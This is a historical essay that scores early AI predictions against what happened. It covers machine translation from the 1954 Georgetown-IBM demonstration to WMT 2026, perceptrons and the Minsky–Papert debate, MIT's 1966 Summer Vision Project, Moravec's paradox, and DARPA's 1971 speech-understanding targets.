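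Before Deep Blue won, the people who built chess programs had largely given up on the idea that chess would reveal the core of human intellect. Researchers often called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect geneticists used to discover general laws of heredity. In 1990 Thompson thought chess had failed in this role and hoped Go would take it over. McCarthy complained in 1997 that researchers had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies to race. Marsland was more positive, crediting chess with persuading reluctant AI researchers that brute-force search belonged in intelligent systems, for planning as well as for games. That is a real contribution, but a much smaller one than revealing the core of human intellect.

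After Simon's death, Berliner doubted that anyone would try again to build a program that learned to play as people do, now that brute force had succeeded. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, 1/2,500 as many as Deep Blue, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. So chess shared principles with at least some other problems, as the early researchers had believed. But AlphaZero's designers had developed their method mainly for Go, and it learned only games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

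## Setting the quality bar for machine translation

Unlike a chess match, a translation has no clear result that settles whether a prediction came true. The same English translation may be good enough to tell a physicist what a Russian paper is about but much too poor to print. A scorer therefore has to choose a standard of quality before looking for the date when machines met it. Three standards cover most of what forecasters promised. The lowest is that a reader can get the gist of a text, the middle one is that a specialist can use an unedited translation of a technical text, and the highest is that the translation is as good as a professional's.

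### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute and had set up the interpreting system at the Nuremberg trials, led the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how the program worked, mostly from accounts by the people who built it.

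The program had 250 dictionary entries, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules. In Dostert's simplified account, the rules let it copy a word across unchanged, reverse two words, choose a meaning by looking at the next word, choose one by looking at the previous word, leave a word out, or add one. For example, the stem *ugl-* can belong to the Russian word for "coal" or "angle". The dictionary listed both meanings, with a code that sent the program to the next item. If that item was the ending *-a*, a second code selected "angle".

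Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin chose the sentences, and the dictionary held only the words needed to translate them. Most were short statements about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", and about a dozen were on general subjects. Hutchins traced 61 sentences, which fits IBM's claim of "more than sixty". None was a question or contained a negative or a second clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

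The demonstration was genuine. The program ran, and with more dictionary entries it could have translated other chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But Garvin had fitted many of the codes to particular sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them using a code on the word just before the verb. Hutchins calls one such choice "a bit of trickery". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the program chose correctly because "compounds" carried the right code, although the subject of the verb was "science".

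### What people promised for 1959

Dostert told the reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in one end of a machine and get an English book out the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be converting meaning "in important functional areas of several languages". Hurd said IBM would design a computer specially for translation and have it ready in three to five years. The Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic work by then.

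The newspapers made clear how small the program was, but some predicted more than Dostert had. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to translate "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. The *New York Herald Tribune* wrote that a machine would eventually cope with the sentence "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". No other paper reported this prediction, so Hutchins thinks the journalist made it himself.

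Hurd's forecast about hardware was fairly accurate. IBM built a special translating computer for the US Air Force, which was using it by 1964, no more than five years after the later end of his range. The linguistic work went worse. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million afterwards, but within months the researchers had abandoned the coding used in the demonstration. They had to start again with larger grammars, so the success of 1954 was poor evidence of how much work remained. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who became the field's fiercest internal critic, later described judging the remaining work by an early success as the fallacy of the successful first step.

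### The box in the pen

In 1951 MIT gave Bar-Hillel the first research post in machine translation anywhere, and he convened the field's first conference the next year. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up hope of translating literature by machine and was aiming at technical prose. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) went further, using a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

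"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. When a text says that a toy box is in the pen, readers pick the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The text doesn't give those sizes, so examining more of the surrounding words doesn't help a program. Bar-Hillel showed how a rule about neighbouring words can fail. A program that learns that "pen" near "inkstand" means a writing tool will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

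Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He argued that nobody could write down everything people know, because they infer much of it on the spot. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. Nobody had seriously proposed how a machine could make such inferences when a person would.

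Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers felt closer to success than they were. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settled sixteen of the words and left three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 renderings would remain. The program would seem to have done more than 99% of the work, but the last four words might take many times the effort of the first sixteen. He thought a few per cent of the problem would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

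The argument that good translation needs knowledge of the world is convincing. The conclusion that good machine translation is therefore impossible is much weaker, since it relies on nobody in 1960 having a plan for supplying that knowledge. Bar-Hillel himself was inconsistent about how strong a claim he was making. He wrote that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive in "the foreseeable future", but also that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant.

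He advised pairing a machine with a post-editor, a person who corrects its output. He thought commercial translation of this kind was attainable in the near future.

### The ALPAC inquiry

In October 1963 the government agencies funding machine translation research asked for independent advice, and in April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait to collect on his bets. Pierce later became a critic of speech recognition too.

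ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) drew on a test in which people read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, raw output from the Air Force's machine, and that output after editing. The table shows how much worse readers did with the two machine versions than with the human translation.

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
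| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers of the unedited machine translation understood about three-quarters as much as readers of a human translation. Editing improved accuracy in both subjects but hardly improved comprehension in the earth sciences.

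ALPAC also printed four programs' translations of an article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee compared these with sentences from the Georgetown-IBM program and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair, because Dostert's team had built that program for a handful of sentences, while the later ones had to translate whatever text they were given.

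Machine translation also looked bad on cost. The Air Force spent $36 per thousand Russian words on edited machine translation, compared with $40 for its own human translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per thousand English words, though the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because English usually needs more words than Russian for the same text. Edited machine translation was also slow, taking an average of 109 days per document, and in ALPAC's own experiment editing machine output took as long as translating from scratch.

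ALPAC found no shortage of translators that would justify paying for research. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 a month. The government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years, more than it spent on all its translation in one year.

The committee defined machine translation as going from machine-readable text to useful text without human translation or editing. It found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden success very unlikely but said nobody could rule one out. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but that the date was "anybody's guess".

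In a statement published with the ALPAC report, Pierce proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, and the report itself did not ask the government to abandon the subject. The committee also praised the armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, where a computer printed a glossary for each text. Translators without the glossaries took 66% longer on average. Bar-Hillel was therefore right that machines could soon help translators, although these glossaries were simpler than the draft translations he had in mind and worked better.

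Funders responded to the negative part of the report. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. This complicates the scoring, since a forecast that a technology will not come soon can help to delay it. It is hard to say how much this forecast did so, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digitised text than anyone had in 1966.

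### From rules to neural networks

Rule-based programs came into use before anyone solved Bar-Hillel's problem. Euratom, the European nuclear research body, installed a Georgetown system in 1963. The Air Force replaced its IBM machine in 1970 with a rule-based program called SYSTRAN. By 1981, the European Commission was trying out SYSTRAN on English, French and Italian. In Canada, the program Météo began translating weather bulletins in the late 1970s. Its translations needed little editing because the bulletins used a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns.

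From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM based translation on statistics instead of rules. Their program compared the English and French versions of Canada's parliamentary record to work out which words tended to correspond. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began moving to neural networks in 2016. A neural translator reads a whole sentence before translating it, which made the results far more fluent.

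Claims of parity with professional translators soon followed, including one by Microsoft researchers in 2018 for Chinese news translated into English. Other researchers then found that judges preferred the human translation more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. Some errors are visible only across sentences, such as using different words for the same thing.

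*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) confirmed earlier findings that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from a reference version and to favour literal machine output. Machine translation can therefore reach parity with human translation earlier when crowd workers judge it than when professional translators do.

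The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has made its tests harder in response. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) said in its subtitle that the era of large language models had arrived but translation was "not solved yet". The 2025 task, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025), invited systems for 30 language pairs, used more difficult texts, and had professionals judge documents of several paragraphs. *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* includes a separate warning that multilingual test sets tend to overestimate how well language models handle languages with little written material.

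The 2026 evaluation shows that the human standard has become blurred. WMT (2026) has replaced reference translations written from scratch with machine output that people edited or a program selected. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that ranked the competing systems. In its ranking, human translators working from scratch came between 8th and 20th in the seven language pairs they entered, while people who edited machine output came first or second in all six of theirs. The judge may favor polished text or unfairly penalize translators who depart from the structure of the original, and the ranking alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

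Human annotators still marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems in the 2026 evaluation, 49.1% of them major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). The total includes weak systems, so it does not show how often the best ones fail. On the best-supported reading, leading systems rival an unaided professional on ordinary text in major languages, but parity is unproven for long documents and for languages the systems handle less well.

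### The 1954 promise at three bars

Dostert's forecast was due in 1959 if "five" was his main estimate. Using three years instead would multiply every ratio below by 5/3.

| Bar | Event | Delay | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist, one language pair | Euratom, 1963 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Gist, several languages | European Commission, 1981 | 22 | 5.4 |
| Unedited technical text | neural translation, 2016 | 57 | 12.4 |
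| Parity, major languages | Microsoft's disputed claim, 2018 | 59 | 12.8 |
| Parity, weak languages and long documents | none shown by 2026 | at least 67 | at least 14.4 |

The date when machine translation met the middle bar is a judgement. Repeating the 1965 reading test on each generation of systems would show when the gap closed. A lenient scorer could credit a statistical system, while a strict one would not count the bar as met until large language models, which still make mistakes in technical texts.

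The middle bar is also the fairest one for Dostert. In 1955 he described the aim as clear, complete and intelligible statements that might need some changes of style, which is more than gist but less than a professional's finished work. He had limited his forecast to "important functional areas", so machine-translated weather bulletins might earn him partial credit from the late 1970s, but they covered only one area and one pair of languages, well short of what he predicted. Only the *Christian Science Monitor*'s version, which promised all languages, should be held to the bar in the last row.

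### The sceptics at the same bars

Whether ALPAC was right about its own time depends on the meaning of "useful". If three-quarters of normal comprehension counts, useful machine translation already existed when the committee denied it. At the middle bar, the denial was correct, and the forecast that nothing was in immediate prospect held for about fifty years. Later successes do not refute ALPAC, because it never said that useful machine translation was impossible. It was less perceptive about demand. The committee asked whether American officials lacked translators, and they did not, but most people who now use free online translation would never have hired a translator.

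Bar-Hillel was right that no program of 1960 could work out the meaning of "pen", and that high-quality automatic translation lay beyond the foreseeable future, since it took more than half a century. He was wrong that no imaginable program could work out the word's meaning. His sentence is a poor test of today's systems because it is famous and they may have learned the answer. Winograd schemas are better evidence because they pose the same kind of problem in other sentences, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." By 2019 a language model was answering about 90% of them correctly.

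Bar-Hillel (1962) later went further, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Approaching human quality is a lower bar than matching it, and neural systems had cleared that lower bar for major languages by 2018 at the latest. In his partial defence, he had allowed in the sentence before the quoted one that a radical change in the whole approach might end the impasse. That change came from learning patterns in enormous quantities of text, but his 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, had criticised the "overestimation of statistics".

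Bar-Hillel's advice about editors has lasted longer than his claims of impossibility. He said that matching a qualified translator's quality would require a post-editor, and in 2026 the automatic judge still gave the highest average rank to machine translations corrected by people.

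## Perceptrons, computer vision and the misjudged difficulty of perception

The neural networks that made machine translation fluent descend from the perceptron, a learning machine Frank Rosenblatt announced in 1958. Rosenblatt promised too much too soon, but his critics were wrong about the networks that came later. Such cases need one score for direction, which records whether a forecaster was right to back or dismiss an approach, and another for timing, which measures the delay, as before. Scored on timing alone, Rosenblatt, whose approach worked half a century late, would look little better than someone whose approach never worked. Direction is easier to get right, because a supporter who sets no deadline can always ask for more time, so it should count only once the predicted event has happened.

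### How a perceptron learns

In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers 1 if the sum reaches a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, otherwise 0

To train a perceptron, a person shows it examples with known answers. If it answers correctly, its weights and threshold stay the same. If it answers 0 and should have answered 1, the learning rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If it answers 1 and should have answered 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1.

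Suppose a perceptron has to learn "or", meaning that the answer is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. Both weights start at 0 and the threshold at 1. The perceptron gets (1, 0) wrong, then (0, 0), then (0, 1), then (0, 0) again. After a correction for each mistake, both weights and the threshold are 1, and it gets every case right.

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a more elaborate machine. Light-sensitive points sent impulses to "association units", each connected to randomly scattered points, and these sent impulses to the units that gave the answer. Only the strength of the association units' output changed with experience. In this first version, the output of active units grew stronger, and the rule that corrects mistakes came slightly later. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* credits the mathematician Albert Novikoff with a proof, published in 1962, that the rule always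 finds weights that get all the examples right if such weights exist.

For some tasks no such weights exist. The standard example is exclusive-or, "one or the other but not both":

| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so the fourth condition cannot also hold.

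An extra layer solves the problem. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third subtracts the second's output from the first's and answers 1 if the result is at least 1. This network gets all four cases right, but a person chose its weights. The learning rule can't correct a unit in the middle because nobody has told the machine what that unit's answer should have been.

### What Rosenblatt wrote and what the *Times* printed

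Rosenblatt's journal article is cautious. He called the perceptron a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" and used it to ask how brains store information. That description includes no date to score.

The famous version of the perceptron prediction comes from the *New York Times* of 8 July 1958. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes its report that the Navy, which funded the work, had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to Rosenblatt himself the claim that one could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. The *Times* did report him as saying so, but only "in principle", which makes it a claim about possibility and not a forecast.

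Rosenblatt (1961) blamed the press, writing that newspapers had covered the announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and citing an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also admitted that his early results had lacked mathematical rigour. Rosenblatt (1962) insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", not an invention for recognising patterns.

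Rosenblatt shared the blame, though. In his laboratory's magazine in the summer of 1958, he wrote that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). Because the words are his and not a reporter's, the prediction should be scored. A generous reading of "about to" puts the due date at 1960.

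By then his group had the Mark I, a room-sized machine. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, it had 400 light sensors. It could learn to tell simple patterns apart, but it was far from able to identify its surroundings.

The Navy's list has no due date, so it can be scored only on direction. By 2026, machines that use neural networks can see, talk, write and walk. None builds copies of itself unaided, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. Four of the six predictions have come true, which is better than the list's reputation as a joke would suggest, but they had 68 years to do so.

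### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Its theorems, which still hold, go well beyond exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert allowed each association unit to compute anything, as long as it looked at only part of the picture, and asked what the final weighted sum could decide. A perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit looks at every point. (Exclusive-or is the same problem with two points.) To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs some unit to look at more and more points as the picture grows, so no fixed limit on points per unit is enough.

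Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron to several trainable layers was "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Readers who remember *Perceptrons* as a proof that neural networks cannot work are confusing this judgment with the book's theorems.

The usual story is that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* ended neural network research by cutting off its funding. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines the "official" version, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress was impossible. Olazaran argues that this reading took hold because symbolic AI was by then an established field with its own money and authority, and that researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert also objected to the standard history,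 writing in *One AI or Many?*, an essay reprinted by Daily Papert, that it gave him a part in something like a fairy tale.

Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds up the rest of a technology. The dates support him, since researchers were stuck on this problem years before *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. Rosenblatt (1963) edited a report containing a mathematician's paper on four-layer perceptrons, so his group was already working on adding layers, the obvious remedy for the limits of simpler networks. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to Shakey, a robot that reasoned symbolically, in 1966. Early funding also favored symbolic AI. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites a Navy official, Marvin Denicoff, on how much more the Defense Department's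 research agency ARPA gave symbolic AI than the Navy gave Rosenblatt.

The book probably discouraged newcomers and gave funders a respectable reason for a choice many had already made. But it cannot have caused decisions taken three years before it came out. The approach also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971.

### The reversal in 1986 and 2012

A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. Replacing the jump with a smooth curve makes it possible to calculate how each weight affects the final error. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output, using each layer's result to calculate the next, so one pass gives a correction for every weight in the network. Paul Werbos described the method in a 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made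 it widely known in 1986, when they and their colleagues trained layered networks on problems including exclusive-or and parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even).

That refuted the guess that extending perceptrons to multiple layers would be sterile, at least for small problems. Mitchell writes that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but did not scale up, and that success on larger problems came around 2010 with huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

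The decisive result came in 2012, in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with about 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Each input image was 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers, about 376 times as many as the Mark I's sensors supplied.

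| Forecast | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, 1958: a learning machine is about to identify its surroundings | right | due about 1960, met for photographs in 2012, 52 years late |
| The Navy in the *Times*, 1958: six abilities | right on four | no due date |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: adding layers is sterile | wrong | lasted 17 years on small problems and 43 on photographs |

Rosenblatt scores "right" for predicting that machines would learn to see from examples, although he was wrong about nearly everything that determined when they would. The score needs two qualifications. First, people had labelled those 1.2 million photographs, so the network did not learn "without any human training". Second, the network that succeeded was not the machine he described in 1958, which had random connections and a single trainable layer. In 1962 he tried passing corrections back through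 the layers, but he had no reliable way to calculate them with threshold units.

Minsky and Papert's guess was a worse guide for funders than the table suggests. A funder who followed it in 1969 would have missed little of practical value for a long time. But if more people had worked on layered networks in the 1970s, backpropagation might have become widely known earlier, although its practical success would still have had to wait for large collections of photographs and faster chips.

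### The Summer Vision Project

While Rosenblatt's followers were trying to build machines that learned to see, MIT set out to program a machine to see. In *The Summer Vision Project*, dated 7 July 1966, Papert (1966) divided the work among the laboratory's summer workers, with Gerald Sussman, then a student, as coordinator. The programs were to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. The approach was symbolic. A cylinder, for example, would be described as having one smooth convex face and another bounded by four segments, and rules would match such descriptions to regions of the picture.

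The July goal covered scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, each face uniform in colour or texture, against a plain background. The first priority for August was the same kinds of object with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it or a cylindrical battery. Objects like tools and cups would come after that.

Papert wanted the summer's work to produce "a significant part of a visual system" and hoped it would be complex enough to be a landmark. That was more modest than the plan people now describe, which was to solve vision in one summer. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) describes it as an attempt on most of the open problems in computer vision, still unfinished after 57 summers. The July goal was not absurd, since Lawrence Roberts at MIT had worked out the shape and position of simple solids from clean photographs in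 1963.

Little survives of what the summer produced. *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966) is a 25-page description of programs that worked on a square array of picture points. Leslie Lamport, who later became a leading computer scientist, wrote in a note on it that he had no memory of the document and that it was "of no technical interest". At the end of 1970, the laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T.* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) still had a section on the vision project.

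| Goal | Due | Met | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain balls, bricks and cylinders | July 1966 | about 1970, for blocks | 4 years |
| Patterned objects, such as a cigarette pack | August 1966 | about 1999 | 33 years |
| Tools and cups | August 1966 | 2012 | 46 years |

All three dates are judgements. In 1970 an MIT robot used a camera to copy a simple structure of blocks. The date for patterned objects is that of David Lowe's method, which found known objects in cluttered scenes by matching small distinctive patches. The printing on a cigarette pack confused Papert's region-finding programs, but it provides many such patches, which made the pack easy for Lowe's method. The 2012 network's thousand categories included hammers, screwdrivers and coffee mugs. It named objects without outlining them, so for a scorer who requires both, as Papert did, the date would be about 2017. The time ratios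 run into the hundreds, but because the horizon was only eight weeks, they add little information beyond the delays.

### Moravec's explanation

By the 1980s, it was clear to people who built robots that perception was harder for computers than narrow reasoning. Hans Moravec worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera. He reports in *Mobile Robots* (1984) that it moved a metre at a time, computed for about 15 minutes before each move, and took about five hours to cross a large room. Expert systems on similar computers reasoned about narrow problems at roughly human speed.

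Moravec stated the paradox in *Mind Children* (1988), writing that it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at draughts, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

His explanation was evolutionary. In 1984 he reckoned that natural selection had been improving the senses and muscle control for a billion years and common-sense reasoning for perhaps a million, whereas deep abstract thought was a "parlor trick" a few thousand years old. (In 1988 he put its age at up to 100,000 years.) He argued that old skills feel effortless because they use large parts of the brain very efficiently, while new skills use the brain badly. For example, if engineers could rewire one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons as an adding circuit, it would add a thousand numbers a second, and the whole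 brain rewired this way would be 100,000 times faster than a 1984 computer. People are slow at arithmetic because their brains are badly organised for it, but their brains are well organised for seeing, so a computer has to match the full effort the brain puts into vision.

This makes the paradox a claim about computer power that should stop holding as computers improve. Moravec expected "fair motor and perceptual competence in less than a decade", so by 1994, and human equivalence in twenty years. The first prediction is vague, but a reasonable marker for it is 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. That is 11 years late, with a time ratio of 2.1. Human equivalence was due in 2004 and is at least 22 years late. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, again thought the next decade's computers would make reptile-like senses and movement possible, which moved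 the due date from 1994 to 2001.

### Was it ever true?

Before Moravec made the idea famous, Allen Newell (1983) called it "a myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals are hard to automate. He traced it to a split in the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers who worked with symbols chose problem solving and those who worked with continuous quantities chose recognition. By 1965 they were separate fields, and recognition looked intellectually trivial to the symbol researchers. Mitchell quotes a similar remark by Simon, that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", about the time it takes to recognise one's mother.

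The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a different objection in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. He writes that nobody has tested the paradox and that a fair test would need a sample of all tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither kind interesting, he argues, and if they look only at tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, it will inevitably seem that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

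This is a convincing argument against a general law, and a small check of the outcomes already dated supports it. As Moravec would expect, machines settled the Robbins conjecture in 1996 and won at chess in 1997, well before they could name a cup in 2012. But they could name a cup about four years before they could translate a technical article usably and 14 years before one proved an important new theorem, though both are adult skills. These five cases aren't a fair sample either, because they are ones that forecasters happened to care about. Even if there is no general law, Papert was wrong to allow only a few weeks for cups.

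Narayanan's claim that reasoning in open-ended fields is still very much unsolved is less convincing, because OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem came four months later. He could answer that a proof can be checked, unlike most legal or medical arguments, and he suggests that a lack of such checks may be what limits machine reasoning.

Moravec's paradox mostly no longer applies to vision. Narayanan notes that people stopped citing vision as an example after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. Driving has followed more slowly. Mitchell lists carmakers and journalists who wrongly predicted self-driving cars for 2020, but in January 2026 Narayanan wrote that such cars were on the road and much safer than human drivers. Both advances partly support Moravec's view, since faster chips contributed to them.

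Moravec's paradox still holds in the home. In 1984 Moravec gave the example of a general task as fetching a cup from a room three doors along a corridor. In 2022 Google's robots completed about three-quarters of 101 roughly similar requests in a mock office kitchen. In 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, which remote human operators would guide through chores it had not learned. Narayanan's essay describes a machine that folds clothes and loads the dishwasher as something people are still waiting for.

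Computing power alone doesn't explain the lag in robotics, because cheap graphics cards passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2017. A more likely cause is that the web supplied billions of photographs and pieces of text but very few records of what hands feel and do. Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the lag, since robotics could improve suddenly, as computer vision did in 2012.

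Shannon's forecast about robots has fared worse than Moravec's. Mitchell quotes Shannon as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years, or by 1976 at the latest. If a machine that needs a remote operator for unfamiliar chores does not count, the forecast is at least 50 years late, with a time ratio of at least 4.3.

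## Checking the DARPA speech targets against their purpose

In 1971, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, gave several teams five years to make a computer understand speech. Its advisers had set written criteria for success beforehand. One program met nearly all of them on time, yet the agency stopped funding the work. The written criteria and the purpose behind them therefore need separate scores.

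### Pierce's letter of 1969

John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation, attacked speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people often don't hear every word distinctly but follow speech because they know what a conversation is about and can guess the rest. Furui (2015), a Japanese retrospective with the same title, recounts Pierce's example of a noisy train, where native English speakers follow talk that fluent foreigners cannot.

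Pierce concluded that a machine that could type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless its intelligence and knowledge of English were comparable to a native speaker's. He estimated that programs recognised about 95% of words when the vocabulary was small and the speakers few, but saw no economically sound use for this. He also thought that researchers had learned nothing basic and were wasting money.

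According to Furui, the letter halted speech recognition research at Bell Labs, and the work resumed some years later under Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

### The target of 1971

Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office at ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that he did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a program that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more.

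The table compares the advisers' specification with the results of Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The main source for both is *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980).

| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech, without pauses between words | yes |
| Many cooperative speakers of General American | three men and two women |
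| Quiet room, good microphone | computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 training sentences each |
| 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words |
| Highly artificial grammar, constrained task | requests to a document database |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
| A few times real time on a machine running 100 million instructions a second | 28 million instructions per second of speech |
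| Demonstrable in 1976 | demonstrated in September 1976 |

A semantic error is one that changes the request sent to the database, so a program that mishears a word but still retrieves the right documents has not made one. The speed target allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech, and Harpy needed less than a tenth of that.

The weakest item is "many" speakers, since there were only five. Harpy's error rate is better supported, because about nine errors in 184 test sentences is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%, still under the limit. The advisers also asked for "graceful interaction", but they set no measure for it, and the comparison of the systems includes no score for it.

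In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. He had an interest in the result because he led the Carnegie Mellon group, but the record supports him on the dates, and the time ratio is 1.0. It is less clear that the target was a prediction, because the specification gave it "a moderate chance of success". The advisers had set an ambitious target without forecasting that anyone would reach it.

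The other systems did worse:

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Average number of possible next words | Semantic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II, simple grammar | 22 | 1 | 33 | 9% |
| Hearsay-II, richer grammar | 22 | 1 | 46 | 26% |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% |
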